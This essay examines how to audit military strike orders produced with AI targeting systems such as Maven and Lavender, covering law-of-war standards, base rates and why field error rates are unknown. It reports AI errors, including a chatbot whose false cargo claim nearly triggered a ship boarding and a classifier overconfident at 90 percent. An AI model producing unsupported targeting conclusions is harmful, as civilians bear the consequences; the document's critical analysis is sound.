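# Verifying whether AI-produced military orders were warranted when error rates are unknown

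## AI-produced orders and the questions an audit must answer

An AI-produced order is an instruction to use force in which an AI system selected the target, timing or means, whether or not a human later approved it. Israeli forces in Gaza and US forces in Iran have struck targets that software helped to find and rank, and neither has published how often the software was wrong. An audit examines, after the strike, whether such an order was warranted. This can mean that the order was justified by what the people behind it knew at the time, or that it was correct in fact. An order can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

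The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision (software that finds and labels objects in images). Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and still builds the platform. Much of what outsiders know about how Maven works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS that combines public demonstrations, press reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. Demonstrations show the software as its maker wants people to use it, so they are weaker evidence of how a targeting cell uses it under pressure.

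Use of the Maven Smart System is wide and growing. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence that took effect the next month opened the platform to every command in the Marine Corps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026 (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters).

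### From sensor data to strike

Suppose an order calls for a strike on a warehouse that may hold missile launchers. In a planned campaign, work on that order starts long before anyone fires. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the sequence at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, the plans staff turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write the air tasking orders that go out to units. For targets that turn up during the fighting, the US Air Force has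 a shorter chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Maven can bring the warehouse onto a screen from images or from records, and the two routes go wrong in different ways. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. In the image route, computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video, and anything they label a potential target appears in a yellow box for an analyst to validate. In the records route, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven cross-references military databases with open sources, and commanders can call up target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders. An image model may mistake a row of parked buses for launchers. A database search will not make that mistake, but it will keep returning the warehouse as a military site until someone corrects the entry.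 Press reports trace the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to an old entry of this sort.

Either way, the result is a nomination, which is a proposed target that nobody has yet approved. Software then helps rank the nominations (by strategic importance, according to Klare) and pair each with a weapon. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects the target and an algorithm recommends aircraft or other strike assets in the area, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel.

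It is unclear how much large language models contribute to all this, and the sources disagree. Anthropic's model Claude joined the platform in late 2024, and xAI's Grok was in use there by June 2026. According to Defense One, Claude does not recommend targets directly but works as an interface that connects the other modules. Klare writes that the combined system generates and ranks target lists. The evidence on Grok is a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre. According to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley stated that Maven "enabled" US forces to send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, and that Grok is in use within the programme. IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran* notes that the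 filing does not describe what Grok did. Grok might have produced target lists or only processed intelligence that people then used. The lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Grok generated 2,000 targets, but the press accounts of the statement do not support that claim. Stanley also had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, because he was arguing for the data centre's power supply.

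By most accounts, the language models have mainly changed the pace of targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before the models were added and 5,000 afterward, and that the chance to cross-check is shrinking. Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages about one target every three minutes. This rate doesn't show how long people considered each target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand.

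A person then approves the strike, according to the US military. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Before approval, the staff can run a search for civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's version, which checks a set radius around the proposed target against the US military's global No Strike List and any other lists the users choose. The users also set the radius, decide how many times to run the check, and confirm or reject civilians that an AI tool has detected. The magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date. If the warehouse became a clinic last year and no list records the change, the search will not flag it.

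The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through the surveillance feeds. Maven also reviews damage reports and, in Klare's account, produces new target lists from them within minutes. This kind of damage assessment establishes whether the warehouse is still standing, not whether it ever held launchers. The published descriptions of Maven don't include a step for checking that afterward.

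### Nominating, tasking and engaging

The chain above has a person near its end. Other arrangements include a person earlier or not at all, and people often conflate these arrangements in public debate.

Most commonly, a system nominates targets and a human approves them. Software that works this way is called a decision-support system, and its use in war is well documented. Maven is one example, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli ones, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to pose a threat, using features such as calling patterns, social-media links and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Nearly everything public about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.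 Israel claims that a human operator must always approve a lethal action, and has compared the software to a glorified spreadsheet.

A system may also assign tasks to units, telling a particular battery or aircraft to carry out a particular strike. Less evidence of this has been published. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and drafts a course of action for it, including the direction of attack and the munition. In the published accounts, a person still clicks to issue the proposed tasking. Anything beyond this is still planned or being tested. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes an "Agent Network" project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning operations to executing strikes, but the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club cautions that the document proves only an intention, not a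 working capability. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents that helps commanders of battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters, though the agents only advise. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, an article from the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru, attributes this information to the US Government Accountability Office.

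Finally, a weapon may select and engage a target by itself. The United Nations describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Maven falls outside this description. Weapons that fit some version of it have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues list missiles that home in on radar emissions and anti-ship missiles that pick one vessel out of a group, all within limits that people set before launch. Newer products add machine learning. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A South Korean anti-tank missile carries a target-recognition algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues note that this equals less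 than ten hours of film and ask whether it is enough. Evidence of how well such products work in combat comes largely from their makers' claims. Aircraft that plan and fly a whole mission alone are still in development. In one test, software from the German firm Helsing flew a fighter against a piloted one, with a human supervisor on board.

An auditor of a decision-support system can check whether a named person approved a specific target. When a weapon selects its own targets, no one approves them individually. The last human decision is to launch the weapon into a certain area with certain settings, so the auditor has to examine that decision.

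### False nominations and missed targets

A false nomination is a nomination of a person or object that was not a lawful target. A missed target is a lawful target that the system fails to nominate. Identifying either error requires the ground truth, which is what the person or object actually was, as far as later inquiry can establish.

In an invented example, a system scans 10,000 buildings, flags 90 percent of the military ones, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones. How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines and is outside the system's control.

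| | 1 building in 100 is military | 1 building in 2 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct nominations | 90 | 4,500 |
| Missed targets | 10 | 500 |
| False nominations | 198 | 100 |
| Precision | 31% | 98% |

Precision is the share of nominations that are correct. In the left-hand column, the software flags 288 buildings, and 198 of them are civilian, even though it handled 98 percent of the civilian buildings correctly. In the right-hand column, the same software is almost always right when it flags something. A manufacturer could test it on a range full of tanks, report the precision from the right-hand column in good faith, and sell it to an army that will use it over a city. An auditor wants the field error rate, which is the share of nominations or orders in actual operations that are wrong. No such figure is public for Maven.

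Woodcock and Dorsey argue that some error is unavoidable, because these models produce statistical inferences without verifying anything. That seems right, but it shows only that the error rate is above zero. The rate depends a good deal on how people use the software. Young Journalists Club relays an example from Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser. A soldier suspects a house because a black pickup is parked near it and asks the system for evidence. Seconds later it returns 15,000 apparent confirmations, but the house can still be the wrong one. The software found what the soldier asked for and left out what did not fit, without inventing anything. Many of the 15,000 items may also come from a single original report.

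An auditor tracing such a nomination runs into opacity, the inability to see why a system gave an output. The opacity is partly technical, because a neural network computes a building's score from a great many numerical weights, none of which can be read as a reason. Secrecy adds to it, since armed forces classify the feeds, the software and the lists. Woodcock and Dorsey add that the smooth single interface hides the layers of computation from the operators too, so the people who approved a strike may be unable to say where its data came from.

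### What an audit asks

An audit of an order has three questions to answer:

1. Was the target in fact lawful?
2. Was the order reasonable, given what the people who issued it knew?
3. Was the procedure reliable enough to use?

Lawfulness in fact, reasonableness and reliability require different evidence. Lawfulness in fact depends on ground truth, which investigators gather at the site and from sources the attackers may never have had. Reasonableness depends on what was on the screens and in the reports at the time, and the law of war judges commanders mainly by this standard. Reliability is a property of a method across many uses, so a single order, good or bad, provides little evidence about it.

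A case from the spring of 2026 shows how the answers to these questions can differ. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with open sources and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report, which commanders treated like any other. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when officials reread the report, found out how the analyst had made it, and called the operation off. The case is a borderline example of an AI-produced order,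 since the analyst was already asking about this ship and the chatbot supplied the reason to board it.

If the boarding had gone ahead, the order would have been factually wrong, because the reported cargo was not there. One could argue either way about whether it would have been reasonable. The commanders had a properly formatted report from a proper source, with nothing on it to warn them, but a closer reading was possible and did expose the error in the time available. The procedure was much more clearly inadequate. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials told CNN no single standard exists for checking AI-generated information, and CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

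If the chatbot had made the same unsupported guess and the components had happened to be in the hold, the order would have been factually correct and the commanders no less reasonable than before. The procedure would have been just as bad, but an inquiry that checked only the cargo would have had no reason to examine it.

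## What makes an order warranted

Courts mostly judge an order by whether a reasonable commander could have given it, knowing what this commander knew or should have found out, rather than by whether it was correct in fact. Lawyers trace this standard to a trial over the burning of villages in northern Norway.

### The Rendulic rule

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic was withdrawing a German army from Finland into Norway under Soviet attack. His men removed most of the population of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, and destroyed its houses, roads and ports so that pursuing Soviet forces could not use them. They did not follow as far as he had expected. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him in the Hostages case, and the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces much of the judgment. The judges accepted that, in retrospect,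 the destruction may have served no military need, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He knew that the Soviets had ships and open land routes, and cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

The Hostages tribunal wrote mostly about honesty. Nobuo Hayashi, summarising a book on the case in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2023), writes that current law also requires the error to be reasonable. An attacker who errs because he did not check his information has acted unreasonably. The judges came close to this requirement in another part of the judgment, where they wrote that a commanding general who receives incomplete reports must demand better ones, and that he cannot use his ignorance as a defence if he doesn't.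 They were discussing crimes in occupied territory, so the passage applies to targeting only by analogy. Still, it is hard to read the judgment as a whole as excusing a commander simply because he didn't know.

The case is also a warning about applying the rule. The historians Hayashi cites think Rendulic never considered it necessary to destroy the whole region. The idea came from Josef Terboven, who governed occupied Norway for the Nazis and had political reasons for it, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October 1944. The prosecutors did not challenge contradictions in the testimony, and the judges largely accepted Rendulic's account. An auditor could make the same mistake by asking a commander what he believed without having records from the time to check his answer against.

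Whether an order meets the factual standard depends on the facts at the time of the strike, not on anyone's beliefs. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that became a clinic last year fails the test today. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so an investigator may need to establish what a person was doing at the time of the strike.

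The two standards combine in four ways:

| | Right in fact | Wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Syria, 2018: US troops under attack near Deir al-Zour identify the attackers and call in air strikes | Norway, 1944: Rendulic lays Finnmark waste to stop an invasion that never comes (as the tribunal saw it) |
| Unreasonable | Invented case: a staff strikes a warehouse because of a ten-year-old database entry that nobody checked, and missile launchers are inside | Gaza, 2024: Israeli forces strike a marked aid convoy |

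The Syrian example follows Waldman and Paradis's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022), which stresses that US forces had identified the threat themselves instead of relying on a partner's report. The convoy in the table belonged to the charity World Central Kitchen. Its entry is based on Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, which describes the convoy as visibly marked, rather than on a court ruling.

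Outsiders can usually learn whether a target was wrong before they can learn whether the decision to strike it was reasonable. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook water jugs for explosives. Nobody now disputes that the target was wrong. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether the people watching the car made a reasonable mistake because, according to Just Security, the inspector general who investigated cited confirmation bias but kept the report classified.

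In the warehouse case, as with the lucky guess about the cargo ship, a good result hides a bad procedure. Hayashi raises the same problem about Rendulic. If the Soviets had come, the burned province would have slowed them down, and Hayashi asks whether anyone could then object that the plan had served a different purpose. The result might be enough for a military historian, but it can't be enough for an auditor, because the same staff will use the same database again.

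### The duties to verify and to presume

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. If attackers are in doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 requires them to presume, when in doubt, that a building "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is not contributing to the enemy's military action. This presumption doesn't cover military buildings such as radar stations.

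The treaty binds 174 states, according to Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, includes many of the same rules. Schmitt cites the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2004 that the rule on doubtful persons is customary. The US government had already accepted the rule on doubtful buildings in the 1990s, when it joined a treaty on mines that states the rule in identical words.

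The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians.

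Several military lawyers disliked the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts call the presumption a "misnomer" in *2023 DoD Manual Revision: The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). Schmitt, who supports the revision, concedes that the word "presumption" might make troops overcautious, because soldiers ask themselves whether a target is lawful, not whether they have rebutted a presumption. Voss, in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023), sees confusion over how to apply the new text.

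With AI-produced orders, much depends on what counts as information that "indicates" a military objective. A nomination from the Maven Smart System is information that indicates one, so on a permissive reading every nomination would displace the presumption that the building is civilian. The software's output would in effect settle any doubt. The requirement of feasible precautions weighs against that reading because it obliges the commander to take steps to check whether the indication is reliable.

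### How certain an attacker must be

None of these texts gives a figure for the certainty an attacker needs. Armed forces have used phrases instead, and Schmitt collects several: "reasonable certainty" in US rules for Iraq, "near certainty" in US rules for counterterrorism strikes, and "substantial doubt" in the British manual. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that an attacker may not target a person when someone in the attacker's circumstances, with the same information, could not reasonably believe that the person is a combatant.

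Schmitt thinks an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would have worse consequences for civilians. He considers the alternative view, that these phrases set a fixed level of certainty required for every attack, an oversimplification. Suppose analysts are 70 percent sure of two targets, a launcher about to fire on a city and a shed that may hold spare tyres for army trucks. A "near certainty" rule would forbid both strikes, while Schmitt's approach might permit the first and would almost certainly forbid the second. The revised US manual similarly lists circumstances to consider, including the time available, the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

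The sliding scale fits how armies fight, and a fixed threshold high enough to protect civilians in every case would probably rule out many defensible strikes. But the scale is hard to audit because the attacker estimates both the target's value and the confidence in it, and after a bad strike has a strong incentive to remember the value as high. An auditor can check for this only if someone wrote down both estimates before the strike.

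The scale also requires attackers to judge how reliable an identification is, which is harder when it comes from an AI system. Schmitt wants them to discount the target's value by their uncertainty about this, among other things, and he adds that trained professionals do so intuitively. That may be true when the identification comes from a scout or an analyst they have worked with for years, but it is less clear what their intuition about a new software model would be based on.

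Waldman and Paradis describe a US procedure that uses computer models, field tests and historical data to score the expected damage around a target, and sends riskier strikes to higher-ranking commanders. It is meant to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or below 1 percent where critical infrastructure is at stake. Those figures cover harm to whatever surrounds a valid target. Waldman and Paradis also report steps for identifying the target, but give no percentage for the chance that it is the wrong one.

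### Relying on a system with an unknown error rate

In the earlier example, one building in 100 in a city is military, and software flags 90 percent of the military ones. If it also wrongly flags one civilian building in 1,000, about 90 percent of its nominations are correct, but if it wrongly flags one in 10, only about 8 percent are. A commander who doesn't know the rate of false flags sees the same box on the screen in both cases, and so can't tell whether the nomination is excellent evidence or nearly worthless.

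The case that relying on software with an unknown error rate is itself a failure of precaution rests on Article 57, which requires all feasible precautions, and testing software before a war is feasible. A Just Security article applies this argument to one narrow defect. The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article argues that this falls short of Article 57 and the matching customary law. It proposes pass-or-fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent, is present. The proposal is useful partly because it is so modest that an army that could have run such a test and chose not to can hardly claim that getting the result was infeasible.

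Woodcock and Dorsey say that attacking on data the attacker knows to be outdated is arguably reckless and not an accident. That seems right, but not knowing an error rate is a different situation. It gives an officer only a general reason to check everything, whereas knowing that the target list is outdated gives a specific reason to check an entry.

An officer can check an AI recommendation without understanding the model, for example by sending a drone to look at a targeted building or by asking an analyst who has not seen the software's answer. The Responsible Statecraft opinion piece *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that an officer who cannot inspect the premises of a recommendation is approving it without verifying it. This objection is convincing when the officer has no time for a second look, or when the second look draws on the same database as the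 first.

Defenders of these systems can reply that informants lie, analysts misread images, and armies have never measured how often, yet the law has allowed for this uncertainty. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) describes the rule as covering decisions made in good faith on intelligence that later proves outdated or false. If a commander in 1944 could reasonably act on guesses about Soviet intentions, an unmeasured error rate cannot by itself make reliance unreasonable today.

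The reply succeeds up to that point, but it also shows how little anyone knew about the older methods. After NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed whether the alliance had taken enough care. According to IWPR, the committee reasoned that precautions which work "in a very high percentage of cases" are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. This test of reliability requires a count of the successes, but the committee acknowledged in its report that it had obtained very little usable information on attacks that had not hurt civilians.

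But the comparison with people breaks down in three places. A commander can question an informant about how he knows what he claims, and can stop using him after a bad tip. A single flaw in a widely used model, by contrast, can produce the same mistake in hundreds of nominations before anyone sees a pattern. The third difference is feasibility. Nobody can run an informant through 10,000 test cases overnight, but an army can do this with software, given cases with known answers. Since Article 57 demands what is feasible, it demands more testing of the machine than of the man. (Test results may not carry over to the field, which is a separate difficulty.)

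Woodcock and Dorsey give another reason to reject the comparison. People and software produce the outcome together, so it makes little sense to ask which errs less alone. An analyst who is right nine times in ten when working alone may do worse with software that reports high confidence. An army would therefore have to measure the error rate of people and software working together.

Relying on a system whose error rate is unknown can be reasonable when someone checks each target it nominates against independent evidence. It is hard to defend when the nomination is most of the evidence, the army had time to test the software, and the strike was not urgent. The judgment may also differ between the officer who approves the strike and the people who fielded the software. An officer whose superiors vouched for the system might act reasonably on its output even if they had no basis for vouching.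 Who bears legal responsibility in that case is a separate question.

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that once fast, automated targeting becomes normal, courts and armies may come to judge what is "reasonable" by that pace. An auditor can resist this shift by asking which checks were feasible rather than which ones other staffs usually made. This will matter more if the US military follows its own plans. Targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

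### The proof paradox

Even if an army found that 95 percent of the people its system nominated as targets were fighters, a puzzle from the philosophy of law gives reason to doubt that this would justify killing a particular one of them.

In the proof paradox, a high probability drawn from group statistics seems not to justify acting against an individual, while other evidence with the same probability does. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known version in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, about whom nobody knows anything else. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1 percent, and civil courts generally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people think he should win. The discomfort remains even if 95 percent of the spectators sneaked in, although courts rely on eyewitnesses who may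 well be less accurate than that.

In a military version, 100 men are in a compound and 95 of them are fighters. One officer has a man in his sights and knows only that proportion. A second officer has a report from a scout, who is right 95 percent of the time, that the man in his sights fired a mortar. Each officer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but the scout's report seems a better reason to shoot. Some real strikes may have resembled the first officer's case. Responsible Statecraft claims that US "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted people for being men of military age who lived in a particular town.

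Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that good evidence must have the right causal connection to the fact. The scout reported the man because he fired the mortar, but the statistic has no such connection to whether this particular man was a fighter. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test, which philosophers call sensitivity, that asks whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. If the man had been a cook, the scout would probably have reported something else, but the officer with the statistic would have had the same reason to shoot.

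AI outputs differ in how sensitive they are to the facts. An image model's "launcher" label is usually sensitive, because a parked bus would normally have produced a different picture. A score built from phone contacts and changes of address is less so, because a fighter's cousin, or a relief worker who talks to all sides, could get the same score. An old database entry is not sensitive at all, since it would read the same even if the barracks had become a school. An officer might still find the entry more solid than a score because it shows no statistics.

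Martin Smith instead asks whether a mistake would need an explanation. If the scout is wrong, something must explain it; perhaps he lied or the light was bad. If the man in the compound turns out to be one of the five, no explanation is needed, because five such men were always there. This matters to an auditor because someone can trace an error that has a cause, and perhaps fix it. A classifier falls somewhere between the two cases, because its mistakes have causes in the training data or the image, but engineers often cannot find them.

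Frederick Schauer has defended the sceptical answer that all evidence is ultimately statistical. On this view, we trust the scout because people like him are usually right, and if a score makes fewer mistakes than he does, refusing to use it out of respect for the individual means killing more people by mistake. This argument is stronger in war than in court, because a soldier may attack an enemy fighter for what he is, without showing that he has done anything wrong, and because holding fire can also lead to deaths. The treaty rules don't settle the matter, since Article 50 protects each person about whom there is doubt but doesn't rule out using statistics to resolve that doubt.

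Even on Schauer's view, an officer who has a statistic about a group must still verify. If he can watch the compound for another hour and see who carries a weapon, Article 57 requires him to do so. The sceptic's case is strongest when no further check is feasible and the officer must choose between trusting the score and trusting the scout. He then needs to know how often each is wrong in the field.

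## Why the error rate is unknown

There are only a few published accuracy figures for targeting software, and most are old and hard to interpret. Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Jon Bateman, introducing a Carnegie Endowment podcast on the war in Iran, complained that the US government won't tell the public what its main AI systems do or whether they work. But even an army that released all its records might be unable to state its own error rate, because it may never have collected the facts needed to calculate it.

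### Test results and the field

The Maven Smart System is usually reported to identify objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its reported accuracy falls below 30 percent. Military Times repeated these figures in 2026 and credited them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. They are best treated as historical, and they measure only object recognition. They don't cover the targets that Maven finds by searching databases or the work of the language models it now includes.

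It is also unclear whether "accuracy" here means the share of real vehicles that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate is about missed targets. It is little help in estimating false nominations, because a system could miss most of the tanks in a forest without ever mistaking a bus for a tank.

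Another much-repeated figure comes from a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in 2021. Defense One first reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers had given an experimental program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test under changed conditions, not a combat result.

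The gap between 25 and 90 is the more useful finding because it shows that the confidence on an analyst's screen can't replace a measured error rate. A program computes its confidence from patterns it learned in training, and an unfamiliar image can match those patterns strongly even when it shows something else. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that such failures arise when the data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Carmakers can fix this by filming more streets, but an air force with plenty of overhead imagery still can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly train on artificial images.

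The Pentagon's standard scale rates the maturity of new technology from level 1, for basic principles, to level 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a model could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One field demonstration may be enough for hardware that breaks in predictable ways, but they think an AI system may need thousands of test cases.

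More recent public figures mostly measure speed. In DASH-2, an Air Force exercise that Breaking Defense reported in 2025, AI tools wrote ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. The exercise supplied the targets, so it couldn't show whether software picks the right ones. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that nobody has independently verified a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. They add that saving time doesn't mean the information is right.

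### Bayes' formula

Even a realistic test in one place would not give the precision in another, because precision depends on the base rate, as the example of the 10,000 buildings showed. Bayes' formula gives the exact relation:

```
precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))
```

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of combatants the system correctly flags, and *f* is the share of civilians it wrongly flags.

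Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, catches 90 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. If 2 percent of the people are combatants, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 combatants and 4,900 of the 98,000 civilians, so 27 percent of the people it flags are combatants. If 20 percent are combatants, it flags 18,000 combatants and 4,000 civilians, so 82 percent of the people it flags are combatants.

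The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a combatant by *s/f*, which is 18 in both places. In the first, the odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49, and in the second from 1:4 to 18:4. A good test can estimate *s/f*. But to know the starting odds, the army would have to know how many combatants live in the district, which is close to what it wanted to learn from the software.

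Moving the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone, also changes the precision. If the army in the first district lowers it so that the system catches 95 percent of combatants but wrongly flags 7 percent of civilians, precision falls modestly, from 27 to 22 percent. But of the 2,060 people this adds to the list, only 100, or about 5 percent, are combatants.

*f* also depends on the population, because it is an average over different kinds of civilians. A system that scores people by their phone contacts will seldom flag a shopkeeper, but it may often flag a police officer who speaks to fighters every week. A test on a population of mostly shopkeepers would therefore produce a low *f* that doesn't hold in a district with many officials.

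### Changing software, enemies and civilians

An error rate applies only to the version of a system that was tested. Browne and Bailey warn that a model's performance may drift when its developers retrain it, so a system that was ready when the army fielded it can later become unready. An artillery shell, by contrast, changes little in the few years after its tests. Even if the Pentagon measured Maven's accuracy before Claude and Grok were added, someone would have to measure it again.

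The error rate also depends on the enemy. Matviyuk thinks that automatic targeting works well against large offensives where nobody hides, and Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed installations may have been similarly exposed. The same software could therefore do well in Iran and badly in eastern Ukraine. Fighters who learn that a camera or a phone gives them away will also change their behaviour. The system misses more of them if they switch their phones off, and it may nominate the wrong person as a target if they pass their phones to somebody else.

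War also changes how civilians behave, which may matter more. Yossi Sariel, who headed the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, described in a 2021 book how to build a "target machine". According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the signs of suspicion in the book include repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. Anyone who obeyed had a new address, and many people presumably lost or shared phones. A model trained in quieter years to associate changes of address with militancy would then detect that sign in much of the population. Human Rights Watch could not establish which features Israel's actual system uses, so this source of error is plausible but undocumented.

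### Unchecked nominations and circular labels

Armies and outside investigators examine only some strikes, and they rarely choose them at random. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 300 are not lawful targets. Analysts reject 200, including 150 of those 300. The air force strikes half of the remaining 800, and investigators visit 20 of the sites, mostly where relatives or journalists have complained.

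| What someone counts | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Nominations that analysts approved | 150 | 800 | 19% |
| Strikes | 75 | 400 | 19% |
| Investigated strikes | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Confirmed errors among all strikes | 15 | 400 | 4% |

A critic could quote 75 percent and a spokesman 4 percent, both from real counts, but neither would know the first three rates, because nobody inspected the other 380 strikes or had a reason to visit the 600 buildings still standing. Few people may be available to do those inspections. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

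Even when someone records a result, they may assume that the dead man was a fighter. Suppose an army counts every adult man killed in a nominated house as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise. Nearly all nominations of men would then look correct, including any the software had made at random. If developers later retrained the system on these records, it would learn from its own errors. A relief worker killed because his many contacts gave him a high score would become an example of how a fighter uses a phone. The published accounts of Maven and Lavender don't explain how either military labels the dead in its own data.

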